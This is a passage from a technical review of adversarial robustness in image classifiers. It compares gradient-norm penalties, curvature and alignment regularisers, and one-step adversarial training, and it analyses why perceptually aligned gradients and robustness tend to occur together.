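Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points for training with the gradient penalty and by one point for adversarial training. The likely reason is how double backpropagation, which computes how the weights should change to shrink the input gradient, handles the slopes of the activation function. The input gradient depends on these slopes. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and is constant elsewhere, so double backpropagation treats it as fixed and misses the effect of pushing a unit across the jump. A GeLU's slope changes gradually, so double backpropagation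 can account for how weight changes alter it.

A ReLU network can probably do better than the 6.82%. Clean accuracy collapsed to 16.94%, so training failed at this penalty strength, and a weaker penalty would presumably have left a usable classifier. Finlay and Oberman's networks also used ReLU and became considerably more robust. Their finite-difference method evaluates the loss at a second point, so it picks up some of the jumps that double backpropagation misses. Smooth activations may therefore matter mostly when the penalty is computed exactly.

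Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that, even with smooth activations, training collapsed at the required penalty strength unless they used an adaptive optimiser and began with a very low learning rate. The gradient's length changes drastically in the first steps, and larger updates destabilised the network.

Too weak a penalty may also explain some of the poor results. The penalised networks in Chan and colleagues' comparison with JARN and in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment gained little or no robustness, but they also lost little or no clean accuracy. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose their penalty strength from those that kept at least 97% of normal accuracy. By contrast, the Swin transformer lost more than six points of clean accuracy.

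### Checks for gradient masking

Shrinking a model's gradients might hide them from attacks without making the model robust, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked the penalised Swin transformer in several ways. With most of its components run for 200 steps instead of 100, AutoAttack succeeded on another 0.02% of images. A longer version of AutoAttack, with additional attacks and losses, succeeded on another 0.08%. JARN's accuracy, by contrast, had kept falling as the attack got longer.

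A 100-step PGD attack left the penalised network with 54% accuracy when it used that network's own gradients, and 63.59% when the perturbations were computed on the adversarially trained network. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbations grew. These results don't look like gradient masking.

One-step adversarial training takes about as much compute as the penalty, but on the same transformer it collapsed around epoch 43. By epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under a one-step attack and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The penalised network did not collapse in 100 epochs.

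### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18 and L-infinity perturbations of 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.38% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.74% | 46.66% | 39.60% |
| Adversarial training | 69.81% | 48.85% | 42.05% |

The baseline is weak, with clean accuracy almost 16 points and robust accuracy 10 points below those of the best ResNet-18 on RobustBench with no synthetic images noted. The table is more useful for partly filling a gap in the experiments by Ganz and colleagues, which did not include a penalised network. Their score-based ResNet-18 had 78.56% clean accuracy, close to the penalised network's 77.74%, but only 23.97% under AutoAttack at the same perturbation size. The penalised network was therefore about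 16 points more robust, although its penalty used no target and no diffusion model.

The training recipes differ, and the L1 penalty suits L-infinity attacks, while a cosine loss is better suited to L2. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues don't report L2 results, where the score-based network did best, so the comparison covers only L-infinity attacks. For those, it suggests that shortening gradients directly is much more effective than aligning them.

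### Curvature away from the image

On clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained Swin transformers have almost the same loss gradient size and curvature. The average L2 norm of the loss gradient is 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 for the standard network. The average curvature, measured by how fast the loss gradient can change with a small move in the worst direction, is 0.79 for the penalised network, 0.75 for the adversarially trained one and around a million for the standard one.

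The two robust networks start to differ a short distance from the clean image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss, the gradient's length and the curvature along the path of a five-step PGD attack, and all three grew faster in the penalised network. They also measured how far the loss departs from a straight line between random points within 4/255 of an image, and the average departure was more than twice as large for the penalised network. They suggest that this network may have overfitted to clean images, which would fit Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that short gradients generalise poorly.

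Jakubovitz and Giryes saw the same pattern on MNIST. In their penalised network, the average Jacobian norm was 0.0315 at the original images and 0.055 at the images perturbed by DeepFool. In their adversarially trained network, the norms were much larger but practically equal, at 0.141 and 0.143. Adversarial training searches the neighbourhood of each image, so it keeps the function flat over a wider region. This probably accounts for most of the 4.5-point gap between the two Swin transformers at 4/255.

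A more recent method has a similar limit. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises a few input directions to which the network is most sensitive. The method recomputes these directions at every step without differentiating with respect to the input. For inputs with 784 values, the size of an MNIST image, removing seven of these directions from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of the damage, while removing seven random directions did almost nothing. Training takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, but multi-step adversarial training remains substantially better for large perturbations.

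### Alignment without a target

The gradients of the penalised and adversarially trained Swin transformers follow image edges equally closely, but they aren't identical. The adversarially trained network has more gradient entries very close to zero, nearly all of them in the green colour channel. An attempt to copy this by penalising the green channel more heavily slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

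Among gradients of the same L2 length, the L1 penalty is smaller for those concentrated on few pixels. This could favour gradients that lie on edges, which occupy a small part of most photographs. But the penalty doesn't depend on where the edges are, and an L2 penalty, which treats all directions alike, has also produced clearer gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret's CIFAR-100 network with a gradient-norm penalty generated recognisable images more often than a standard one.

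Linear classifiers on data that lies in a subspace show why shortening a gradient would also align it. The input gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector. A penalty on the vector's length first removes the component perpendicular to the subspace, because removing it doesn't reduce accuracy on natural images. If the weight vector is at 80° to the subspace, removing this component makes the vector 5.8 times shorter. The gradient then lies in the subspace, although the penalty doesn't refer to the subspace.

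The same model may explain why the penalty brings more robustness than an alignment loss. An alignment loss that only rewards the weight vector for lying in the subspace has no further effect once the vector is there, whereas a length penalty still favours shorter vectors. The shortest weight vector that separates the training images by a fixed score is the one whose boundary lies furthest from the nearest image, which is the principle behind support vector machines. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a plausible explanation for the gap between the edge-aligned transformer's 35.02% and the penalised one's 51.58%.

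Ross and Doshi-Velez reported that networks trained with a gradient norm penalty had smoother gradients that made more intuitive sense than those of standard networks, about six months before Tsipras and colleagues published their pictures. If the penalty had produced robust networks with noisy gradients, it would have been a good counterexample to the link between robustness and alignment. Adversarially trained networks showed only a slight improvement in their gradients, though they had trained on one-step attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez judged the gradients by eye and say they can't make quantitative claims about them.

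They also tested whether people found the penalised networks' mistakes reasonable. Eleven subjects each looked at 30 adversarial images and named the most plausible label. On MNIST, subjects chose the attacker's target for 16.4% of the images made from the penalised network and 2.0% of those made from the standard one. On SVHN the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The differences in how often subjects found a mistake unreasonable were not quite significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The study didn't include an adversarially trained network. Iterated targeted attacks on the penalised networks often turned one digit into a convincing version of another, which is perceptual alignment in the stronger sense.

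These small networks had clearer gradients even though they seemed vulnerable to attacks that used those gradients. Alignment may therefore appear at penalty strengths that give little protection, which is hard to explain if alignment is what makes a network robust. But penalising gradient size changes alignment and robustness together, so it can't show that alignment contributes nothing. A better test would shrink a network's gradients by the same amount while training them not to look like anything recognisable, and then measure robustness with AutoAttack.

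## Aligning gradients with nearby gradients or with the input itself

A weakness of the gradient-norm penalty was that the penalised Swin transformer's gradients grew quickly a short distance from each image. Several regularisers address this by making the gradient at an image agree with the gradients nearby. Others align the gradient with the image itself. Researchers call both "gradient alignment", but neither uses a target that shows what a class looks like, so both help test whether perceptual content matters for robustness.

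### Curvature and local linearity

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that fine-tuning a network on adversarial images greatly reduces the curvature of its loss. They trained networks directly for low curvature to test whether it causes robustness or is a by-product of it.

Their analysis treats the loss near an image as quadratic. Let $c$ be the amount the loss can rise before the label changes, $g$ the loss gradient, and $\nu$ the largest curvature in any direction. The smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label then has a length of at least

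$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

If $c$ and $\|g\|$ are both 1, this bound is close to 1 when the curvature $\nu$ is tiny, 0.5 when $\nu = 4$ and 0.25 when $\nu = 24$. Two networks with identical gradients at an image can therefore have very different guarantees.

Their penalty, CURE, is $\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(x + hz) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(x)\|^2$, where $z$ is a unit vector along the sign of the loss gradient and $h$ is a small step. It measures how much the loss gradient changes over that step. They fine-tuned standard networks with CURE for 20 epochs and never trained them to classify perturbed images.

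On CIFAR-10 with L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, a CURE ResNet-18 had 81.2% clean accuracy and 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 79.4% and 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger CURE network had 41.4% accuracy under 20 steps, 41.1% under 100 steps and 44.5% under a gradient-free attack, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain its robustness. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) later tested a published CURE network and reported 39.76% accuracy under a weak attack and 37.57% under an attack that targeted every wrong class in turn.

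Like the gradient-norm penalty, CURE seems to have worked better against L-infinity attacks than Ganz and colleagues' score-based targets. A ResNet-18 trained with those targets had 23.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and lower clean accuracy than CURE. The methods were tested with different attacks, but the small drop in Qin and colleagues' retest suggests that a stronger attack wouldn't close the 12-point gap.

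Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also show that adversarial images made from a CURE network on SVHN resemble the attacker's chosen class, although the CURE penalty contains no information about what digits look like. They judged the resemblance by eye from a few examples.

Qin and colleagues penalised the largest departure from linearity anywhere in the permitted set:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big| \mathcal{L}(x + \delta) - \mathcal{L}(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(x) \big|.$$

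An attack can change the loss by at most $|\delta \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(x)| + \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the loss's largest deviation from its linear approximation near the image. The training objective adds both terms to the loss on the clean image, using a few gradient steps to find the perturbation that violates linearity most. If $\gamma$ is small, the gradient at the image also accurately predicts the loss nearby, so a jagged loss surface can't mislead an attacker who uses that gradient.

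The linearity term can limit the gradient's size by itself. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the loss at $x - \delta$ must be at least zero, which implies that $\delta \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(x) \le \mathcal{L}(x) + \gamma$. A network with a low loss at the image and a nearly linear loss around it therefore can't have a large gradient there. Under the strongest attack tested, a WideResNet trained this way kept 52.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 49.79% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. On ImageNet, the method reached 47% at 4/255 and trained five times faster than adversarial training.

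### GradAlign and the collapse of one-step training

CURE penalises changes in both the length and the direction of the gradient. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, penalised only changes in direction. They wanted to explain catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of one-step adversarial training.

A one-step attack uses only the gradient at the image. It finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same throughout the permitted set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured the average cosine between the gradient at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy:

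$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(x), \nabla \mathcal{L}(x + \eta)\big)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{U}([-\epsilon, \epsilon]^d).$$

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks of 8/255. Around epoch 23, this cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had learned to classify most of the images that the one-step attack produced, and the attack no longer found the images that PGD could still use to fool it.

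The same collapse occurred in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

GradAlign adds one minus this cosine to the one-step training loss. Like Ganz and colleagues' alignment loss, it depends only on the gradient's direction, but its target is the same network's gradient at a nearby point. It requires double backpropagation, which makes training about three times slower than with one-step attacks alone. The table gives averages over five training runs, with robust accuracy measured against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

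| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| One-step attack from a random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| One-step attack, gradient-norm penalty | 77.47% | 46.69% | 56.44% | 13.64% |
| One-step attack, CURE | 80.20% | 47.25% | 62.39% | 25.38% |
| One-step attack, GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
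| Ten-step attack | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

Under AutoAttack, the GradAlign network kept 44.54% accuracy at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255. Its robustness is real, although PGD overestimated it by more than eight percentage points at 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think GradAlign beats the other two penalties at 16/255 because it does not depend on the gradient's length, but CURE's higher clean accuracy there makes the comparison less clear.

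GradAlign didn't improve robustness in settings where training didn't collapse without it. Training with two-step attacks at 8/255 gave 48.43% accuracy under PGD without GradAlign and 47.76% with it. On ImageNet at 4/255, one-step training gave 30.6% without it and 30.5% with it. In these experiments the robustness came from training on adversarial images, and GradAlign kept the attack accurate enough for that training to work.

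A consistent gradient direction isn't enough to make a classifier robust. In a linear classifier with two classes, the loss gradient is parallel to the weight vector at every image, so GradAlign's cosine is exactly 1 no matter how close the decision boundary is. Qin and colleagues' $\gamma$ would detect the problem, because the gradient's length changes sharply around a confidently classified image that is close to the boundary.

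### Linearity along the attack direction

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, argue that GradAlign constrains the network too much, because it rewards consistency in random directions that an attack would never take. In the table above, at 8/255, GradAlign gave about three points less clean accuracy than starting the one-step attack at random, but 2.5 points more accuracy under PGD. Its clean accuracy was close to that of ten-step training, so the loss may mostly be the drop that usually comes with robustness.

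Their own measure, PertAlign, compares the gradient at the start of the one-step attack with the gradient at the image the attack produces. For a step of size $\alpha$ in direction $v$, they show that

$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \, \frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $(Hv)_\perp$ is the part of $Hv$ at right angles to the gradient $g$. The measure therefore registers curvature that turns the gradient and misses curvature that only lengthens or shortens it. The same formula applies to GradAlign if random noise replaces the attack direction. GradAlign's cosine is often higher than PertAlign's because curvature is concentrated in adversarial directions.

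Teymourian and colleagues use PertAlign to monitor training, since one-step training already computes almost everything it needs, but they don't train the network to raise it. Their training method, SORA, adjusts the attack's step size by comparing the slope of the loss along the attack direction at the end of the step with the slope at the start, averaged over earlier batches. With their settings for 8/255, the largest allowed step is 16/255 if the slope keeps at least 68% of its value, and about 5/255 if it falls to zero. SORA then draws a random step between zero and that limit for each pixel value.

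On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step except in a few early batches, so the loss was already linear enough. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept adjusting the step and reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 0.42% for plain one-step training and 1.90% and 1.89% for two recent one-step methods. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the adaptive step, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Changing the attack can therefore provide much of the benefit of consistent gradients in one-step training, without a loss term on the gradients.

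### Consistency in perceptually aligned networks

CURE's success makes it more likely that perceptual targets work partly by making gradients consistent. Ganz and colleagues' class-image targets, $r_i - x$, barely change direction near an image. Random noise of up to 8/255 in each pixel value moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 1. If the target is 15 units long and $r_i$ stays fixed, this noise turns the target by less than 4°. A network that matched such targets throughout the set of permitted perturbations would have nearly constant class gradients there. Ganz and colleagues don't report how consistent their networks' gradients are, but GradAlign's cosine would measure this.

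### DeepDefense and alignment with the input

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, align the loss gradient with the image itself. Their measure is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{x \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}}{\|x\| \, \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|}.$$

Etmann and colleagues' alignment measure also compares a gradient with the image, but it takes the absolute value and uses the class gradient. DeepDefense applies the same idea inside the network by adding a penalty at each chosen layer, equal to one minus the cosine between the layer's features and the gradient of the loss with respect to those features.

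Lin and colleagues' proposition is that if the cosine between the gradient and the image is 1, a perturbation at right angles to the image doesn't change the loss to first order. This holds for any gradient and the perturbations at right angles to it. An attacker would instead follow the gradient, which now points along the image, and the proposition doesn't limit how steep the loss is in that direction. Lin and colleagues argue that perturbations along the image are harmless because they mostly rescale existing features, but this is an additional assumption.

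The alignment also generalised poorly. In the network with three aligned layers, the cosine at the first layer was about 0.54 on test images, compared with roughly 0.93 on training images. At a cosine of 0.54, the gradient's component perpendicular to its target is more than one and a half times as long as its component along the target.

Lin and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked only the test images that every network classified correctly. The table gives the accuracy on those images, averaged over five runs. APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size, and targeted APGD perturbs images toward specific wrong classes.

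| Attack | Standard | Adversarial training | Aligned with image edges | DeepDefense, one layer | DeepDefense, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 27.42% | 53.17% | 70.26% | 77.21% | 77.86% |
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 62.44% | 73.17% | 74.57% |
| APGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 33.79% | 55.41% | 57.82% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.90% | 45.13% | 54.34% | 57.25% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.00% | 28.04% | 15.42% | 21.53% | 19.35% |
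| Reported as AutoAttack | 86.34% | 87.53% | 87.70% | 86.36% | 86.54% |

The last row can't show robust accuracy under the same threat model, because AutoAttack includes APGD, which alone leaves the standard network with 0.12% accuracy. Lin and colleagues say the attacks share one configuration but don't state the perturbation size for these results. If the size was the same throughout, the three-layer network's true robust accuracy on these images is at most 19.35%, below the 28.04% that adversarial training kept under the same targeted attack.

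The other rows show signs of gradient masking. The gradient-free Square Attack was 17 points more effective than PGD against the three-layer network, whereas PGD was slightly more effective against the adversarially trained one. Lin and colleagues' account of DeepFool also fits gradient masking. They say the attack searches along the image, the direction in which most networks are already robust, and so finds only large, visible perturbations.

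Gradient masking probably isn't the whole explanation, because Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left the standard network with only 8.13% accuracy. Lin and colleagues report that all their networks were similarly vulnerable to OnePixel, another gradient-free attack, and concede that gradient-based regularisers probably offer little protection from attacks of this kind.

One of their pictures also shows how easily a gradient can look meaningful. When an attack called Jitter perturbed a photograph of a horse on a black background to fool the aligned networks, the perturbation had the shape of a horse. Like a gradient aligned with image edges, the perturbation mostly reproduces the input's outline.

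## Cases where alignment and robustness come apart, and a possible common cause

JARN was trained with an objective that rewarded image-like gradients, and it had them but almost no robustness. Networks not trained for alignment can also have one property with little of the other. Srinivas and colleagues propose an explanation for why alignment and robustness usually occur together, which also predicts when one should occur without the other.

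### Very weak adversarial training

In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255, where 1/255 is one brightness level per pixel value. They then attacked every network with ten steps of PGD.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
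|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The standard network's gradients looked like a noisy version of the image, while those of all four adversarially trained networks followed the image well. Aggarwal and colleagues also ran a large untargeted attack of 32/255. On the standard network, it added what looked like random noise, but on the others it often changed the image into a member of another class, such as a cat into a dog or a frog into a deer. The network trained at 1/255 therefore seems to have perceptually aligned gradients in both senses, without losing clean accuracy, yet it classifies at most 4.53% of images correctly at the usual perturbation size.

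This network has some robustness, since it keeps 34.33% accuracy at 4/255, where the standard network has practically none. The result counts against the claim that aligned gradients bring robustness at the usual perturbation size, but it fits the weaker claim that they come with some robustness. Aggarwal and colleagues also judged the gradients by eye, which is a poor way to detect differences between four networks whose gradients all look reasonable.

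They did report numbers for a related ability, finding an object in a photograph without having trained on its location. On a dataset of bird photographs, a ResNet-50 with standard training drew an adequate box around the bird 60.37% of the time. Adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the weakest they tried, raised this to 77.93%, but $\epsilon = 1$ gave 74.55% and $\epsilon = 2$ gave 69.93%. When they trained networks on photographed house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits, accuracy was 53.98% for the standard network, between 75% and 78% for the three weaker levels of adversarial training, and 69.25% for the strongest. These are indirect measures of alignment, but in both cases the most robust network didn't score highest.

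### Robust networks that generate noise

Some fairly robust networks fail a harder test of alignment. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, 2026) generated images with 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. They started from uniform random noise and followed the gradient of a class's log-probability until the network was more than 90% confident in that class.

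A network with 43.21% robust accuracy at 8/255 produced unrecognisable images for all ten classes. One with 60.04% produced recognisable images for only a few classes, such as dogs and horses, and one with 71.07% still did so for only some classes.

By contrast, Aggarwal and colleagues' weakest robust network could turn a photograph of a cat into a dog. The starting point probably explains much of the difference, since a photograph already has the outlines and smooth regions of a natural image and noise has neither. The 90% threshold also makes the test harder. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about test images they classify correctly, so the procedure has to find images that the network classifies with more confidence than real photographs. A network can fail this test without having noisy gradients at photographs. The clearest example of a robust network with arbitrary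 class gradients still comes from adding the same function to every logit, which changes the gradients but no predictions.

Salvatore and colleagues also measured how well the subspaces of natural and generated images align. For each class, they found the leading directions that account for 90% of the variance among natural images, and the same number of leading directions among the generated images. They calculated the average cosine of the principal angles, which describe how far one subspace is rotated from the other. The average was about what random directions would give for standard networks, and only slightly higher for the most robust ones. Because the measure uses images generated from noise, it is weak evidence about whether gradients at natural images lie along the manifold.

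They attribute adversarial examples to the high dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They measured this dimension with the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network, about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for natural images of one class. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so an attacker can move the image into the set with a small change.

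They modelled the set as a randomly placed $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in $D$-dimensional space. The perpendicular part of the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid averages $(D-d)/6$, so it shrinks linearly as $d$ grows.

Dimension could be a common cause of alignment and robustness, because the few classes with recognisable samples had the lowest dimension. But all this evidence is correlational, since none of the networks was trained to have a lower dimension. Robustness could just as well cause low dimension, because a network that is insensitive to small input changes has fewer ways to become confident in the wrong class.

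### Alignment across strengths of robust training

Srinivas and colleagues measured alignment numerically in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a gradient-norm penalty, randomized smoothing, a smoothness penalty or L2 adversarial training. They varied the weight on robustness over a wide range for each method and averaged the curves over ten random seeds.

They compared each network's gradient with the class-conditional score from a diffusion model, using the score in place of a perfect classifier's gradient because no perfect classifier exists. For CIFAR-10, they used the score at a noise level of 0.5. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which agrees well with human judgements of image similarity. LPIPS feeds both images to AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and compares the activations inside it.

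They also measured how much random noise changed each network's output. They estimated the manifold of natural images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then split the noise into a part along this manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and tested each separately. The results fall into three regimes.

| Regime | Sensitivity to off-manifold noise | Sensitivity to on-manifold noise | Clean accuracy | Similarity of gradient to score |
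|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher than to on-manifold noise | About the same as without robust training | High | Low, but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than to on-manifold noise | Still about the same | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

The pattern held across training methods. Srinivas and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with small images, also became less aligned and less accurate when the training was excessive. On full ImageNet, they used existing networks, and alignment rose with robustness over the whole range those networks covered.

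Alignment declines in the excessive regime, so making a network less sensitive doesn't always improve its gradients. But the sweep varies training strength and measures the response to random noise, so it doesn't show where alignment peaks relative to accuracy under attack. An excessively robust network may have low accuracy under attack too, because accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy.

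The score is also an imperfect reference for a classifier's gradient. It describes how to make the whole image, including the background, more probable given its class, while the gradient only needs to describe what distinguishes one class from another. Srinivas and colleagues justify using the score by noting that both vectors lie on the same data manifold, but they acknowledge that the approximation is rough.

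### Alignment and off-manifold robustness are the same ratio

Srinivas and colleagues' theorem explains why off-manifold sensitivity and alignment change together. Let $f$ be a classifier's output for one class, $g$ its gradient at an image $x$, and $g_{\text{off}}$ the part of $g$ at right angles to the manifold. Let $u$ be random Gaussian noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ its off-manifold part. They call the classifier $\rho_1$-off-manifold robust if

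$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho_1,$$

and they say that its gradient has $\rho_2$-on-manifold alignment if

$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2} \le \rho_2.$$

For very small noise $u$, the classifier is nearly linear, so the noise changes its output by about $g \cdot u$. If each entry of $u$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared change is $\sigma^2 \|g\|^2$. Off-manifold noise changes the output by about $g_{\text{off}} \cdot u$, so its average squared change is $\sigma^2 \|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. Dividing the second average by the first gives $\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2 / \|g\|^2$, the ratio in the second definition. The two properties are therefore equivalent as the noise goes to zero, with $\rho_1 = \rho_2$. The ratio equals $\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the manifold.

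The theorem doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks, partly because it concerns a ratio, which would stay the same even if the gradient became a hundred times longer relative to the logit gap. A classifier can be completely insensitive to off-manifold noise, with $\rho = 0$, and still be so steep along the manifold that its decision boundary lies very close to every image. An attacker could then change the prediction by moving an image slightly along the manifold.

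The noise in the theorem is also random, while an attacker chooses the direction. Random noise of L2 length $r$ typically changes a linear function of $d$ inputs with gradient $g$ by about $r\|g\|/\sqrt{d}$, whereas the best attack of the same length changes it by $r\|g\|$. On CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, so an attack of length 0.009 can change the function as much as typical random noise of length 0.5.

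The equivalence holds in the limit of vanishing noise at a single image. Srinivas and colleagues point out that extending it to larger noise requires assumptions about how curved the manifold is.

### The Bayes-optimal classifier

The theorem doesn't explain why training for robustness should make a classifier less sensitive off the manifold than on it. Srinivas and colleagues' answer starts with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives each class its true probability for the image. If all classes are equally common, that probability is

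$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid i)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)},$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla p(i \mid x) = p(i \mid x) \Big( \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x) \, \nabla \log p(x \mid j) \Big).$$

The classifier's gradient is a combination of the gradients of the class distributions. Srinivas and colleagues argue that those gradients lie along the data manifold, so the classifier's must too.

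They then split each image into a signal, such as the bird in a photograph, and a distractor, such as the sky behind it. If the distractor has the same distribution in every class, it adds the same vector to every $\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$. The subtraction cancels that vector, so the gradient is non-zero only on the bird. They call the set of signals the signal manifold and conclude that a Bayes-optimal classifier's gradients lie along it. The cancellation is exact only if the sky carries no information about the class even when the bird is known.

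A Bayes-optimal classifier would therefore have gradients that highlight what matters for the class and, by the theorem, would be relatively insensitive to small off-manifold noise. To connect this with human perception, Srinivas and colleagues add a hypothesis, which the theorem doesn't establish, that gradients look meaningful to people if and only if they lie along the signal manifold.

The argument also depends on how the classifier behaves away from natural images. If every image lies exactly on the manifold, the class distributions are zero elsewhere, so the Bayes-optimal classifier is undefined there. Srinivas and colleagues therefore define it on a distribution of noisy images, like the one a diffusion model represents. With this noise, moving straight off the manifold provides little information about the class, so a classifier optimal for noisy images should tend to ignore such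 moves. In that respect, the ideal classifier resembles the smoothed networks that Kaur and colleagues tested.

### Closeness to the ideal classifier as a common cause

The common-cause hypothesis is that robust training brings a network closer to the Bayes-optimal classifier, and that this improves both its gradients and its resistance to attack. Srinivas and colleagues explain the mechanism with the gradient-norm penalty. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of a gradient are at right angles to each other, so the penalty splits into two:

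$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \lambda \|g_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \lambda \|g_{\text{off}}\|^2.$$

The classifier needs some on-manifold gradient to distinguish between classes, so shrinking $g_{\text{on}}$ conflicts with the cross-entropy loss, while shrinking $g_{\text{off}}$ does not. Training should therefore remove off-manifold sensitivity first, as it does for a linear classifier on a subspace, and reduce on-manifold sensitivity only with some loss of accuracy. The sweep showed this order, and accuracy fell steeply once on-manifold sensitivity began to decrease.

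In the linear model, let $m$ be the distance to the boundary along the subspace that contains the images. The distance for an unrestricted attacker is then $m\cos\theta$, or $m\sqrt{1-\rho}$. If the images lie on 98 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and the gradient has no preferred direction, $\rho$ is about 0.97 and the boundary is at 0.18$m$. Reducing $\rho$ to 0.5 moves the boundary to 0.71$m$, and reducing it to 0.1 moves it to 0.95$m$. Perfect alignment could then add only about 5% to the distance, and any further robustness would have to come from increasing $m$.

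This may be why Aggarwal and colleagues' networks all had similar-looking gradients but very different robustness. Adversarial training at 1/255 could have removed most of the gradients' off-manifold component, and stronger training could then have moved the boundary further away along the manifold. They didn't measure the angle between the gradients and the manifold, so this is a guess.

If alignment means that the gradient lies along the manifold, pointing from one natural image towards nearby ones, the theorem makes it equivalent to relative robustness to tiny off-manifold noise, and no experiment could change one without the other. But a gradient can look like an image, as JARN's did, without lying along the manifold. The common-cause account doesn't predict that a training term that changes only the gradients' appearance will make a classifier robust.

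Srinivas and colleagues tested the signal part of the account on MNIST digits with the letter "A" added as a distractor. They knew which pixels belonged to the digit and which to the letter, so they could add noise to each separately. A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit. The difference was much larger for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which also had perceptually aligned gradients.

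*Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients? An Explanation via Off-Manifold Robustness* acknowledges that it has no rigorous explanation of why robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. The penalty argument treats the data manifold and the signal manifold as the same, which they often aren't. Some datasets may also have no useful division into signal and distractor. On ordinary MNIST, the whole digit is signal and the background is empty, and in a dataset with many varied classes, the background itself can help identify the class. Here, even a perfect classifier's gradient might not highlight anything a person would find informative.

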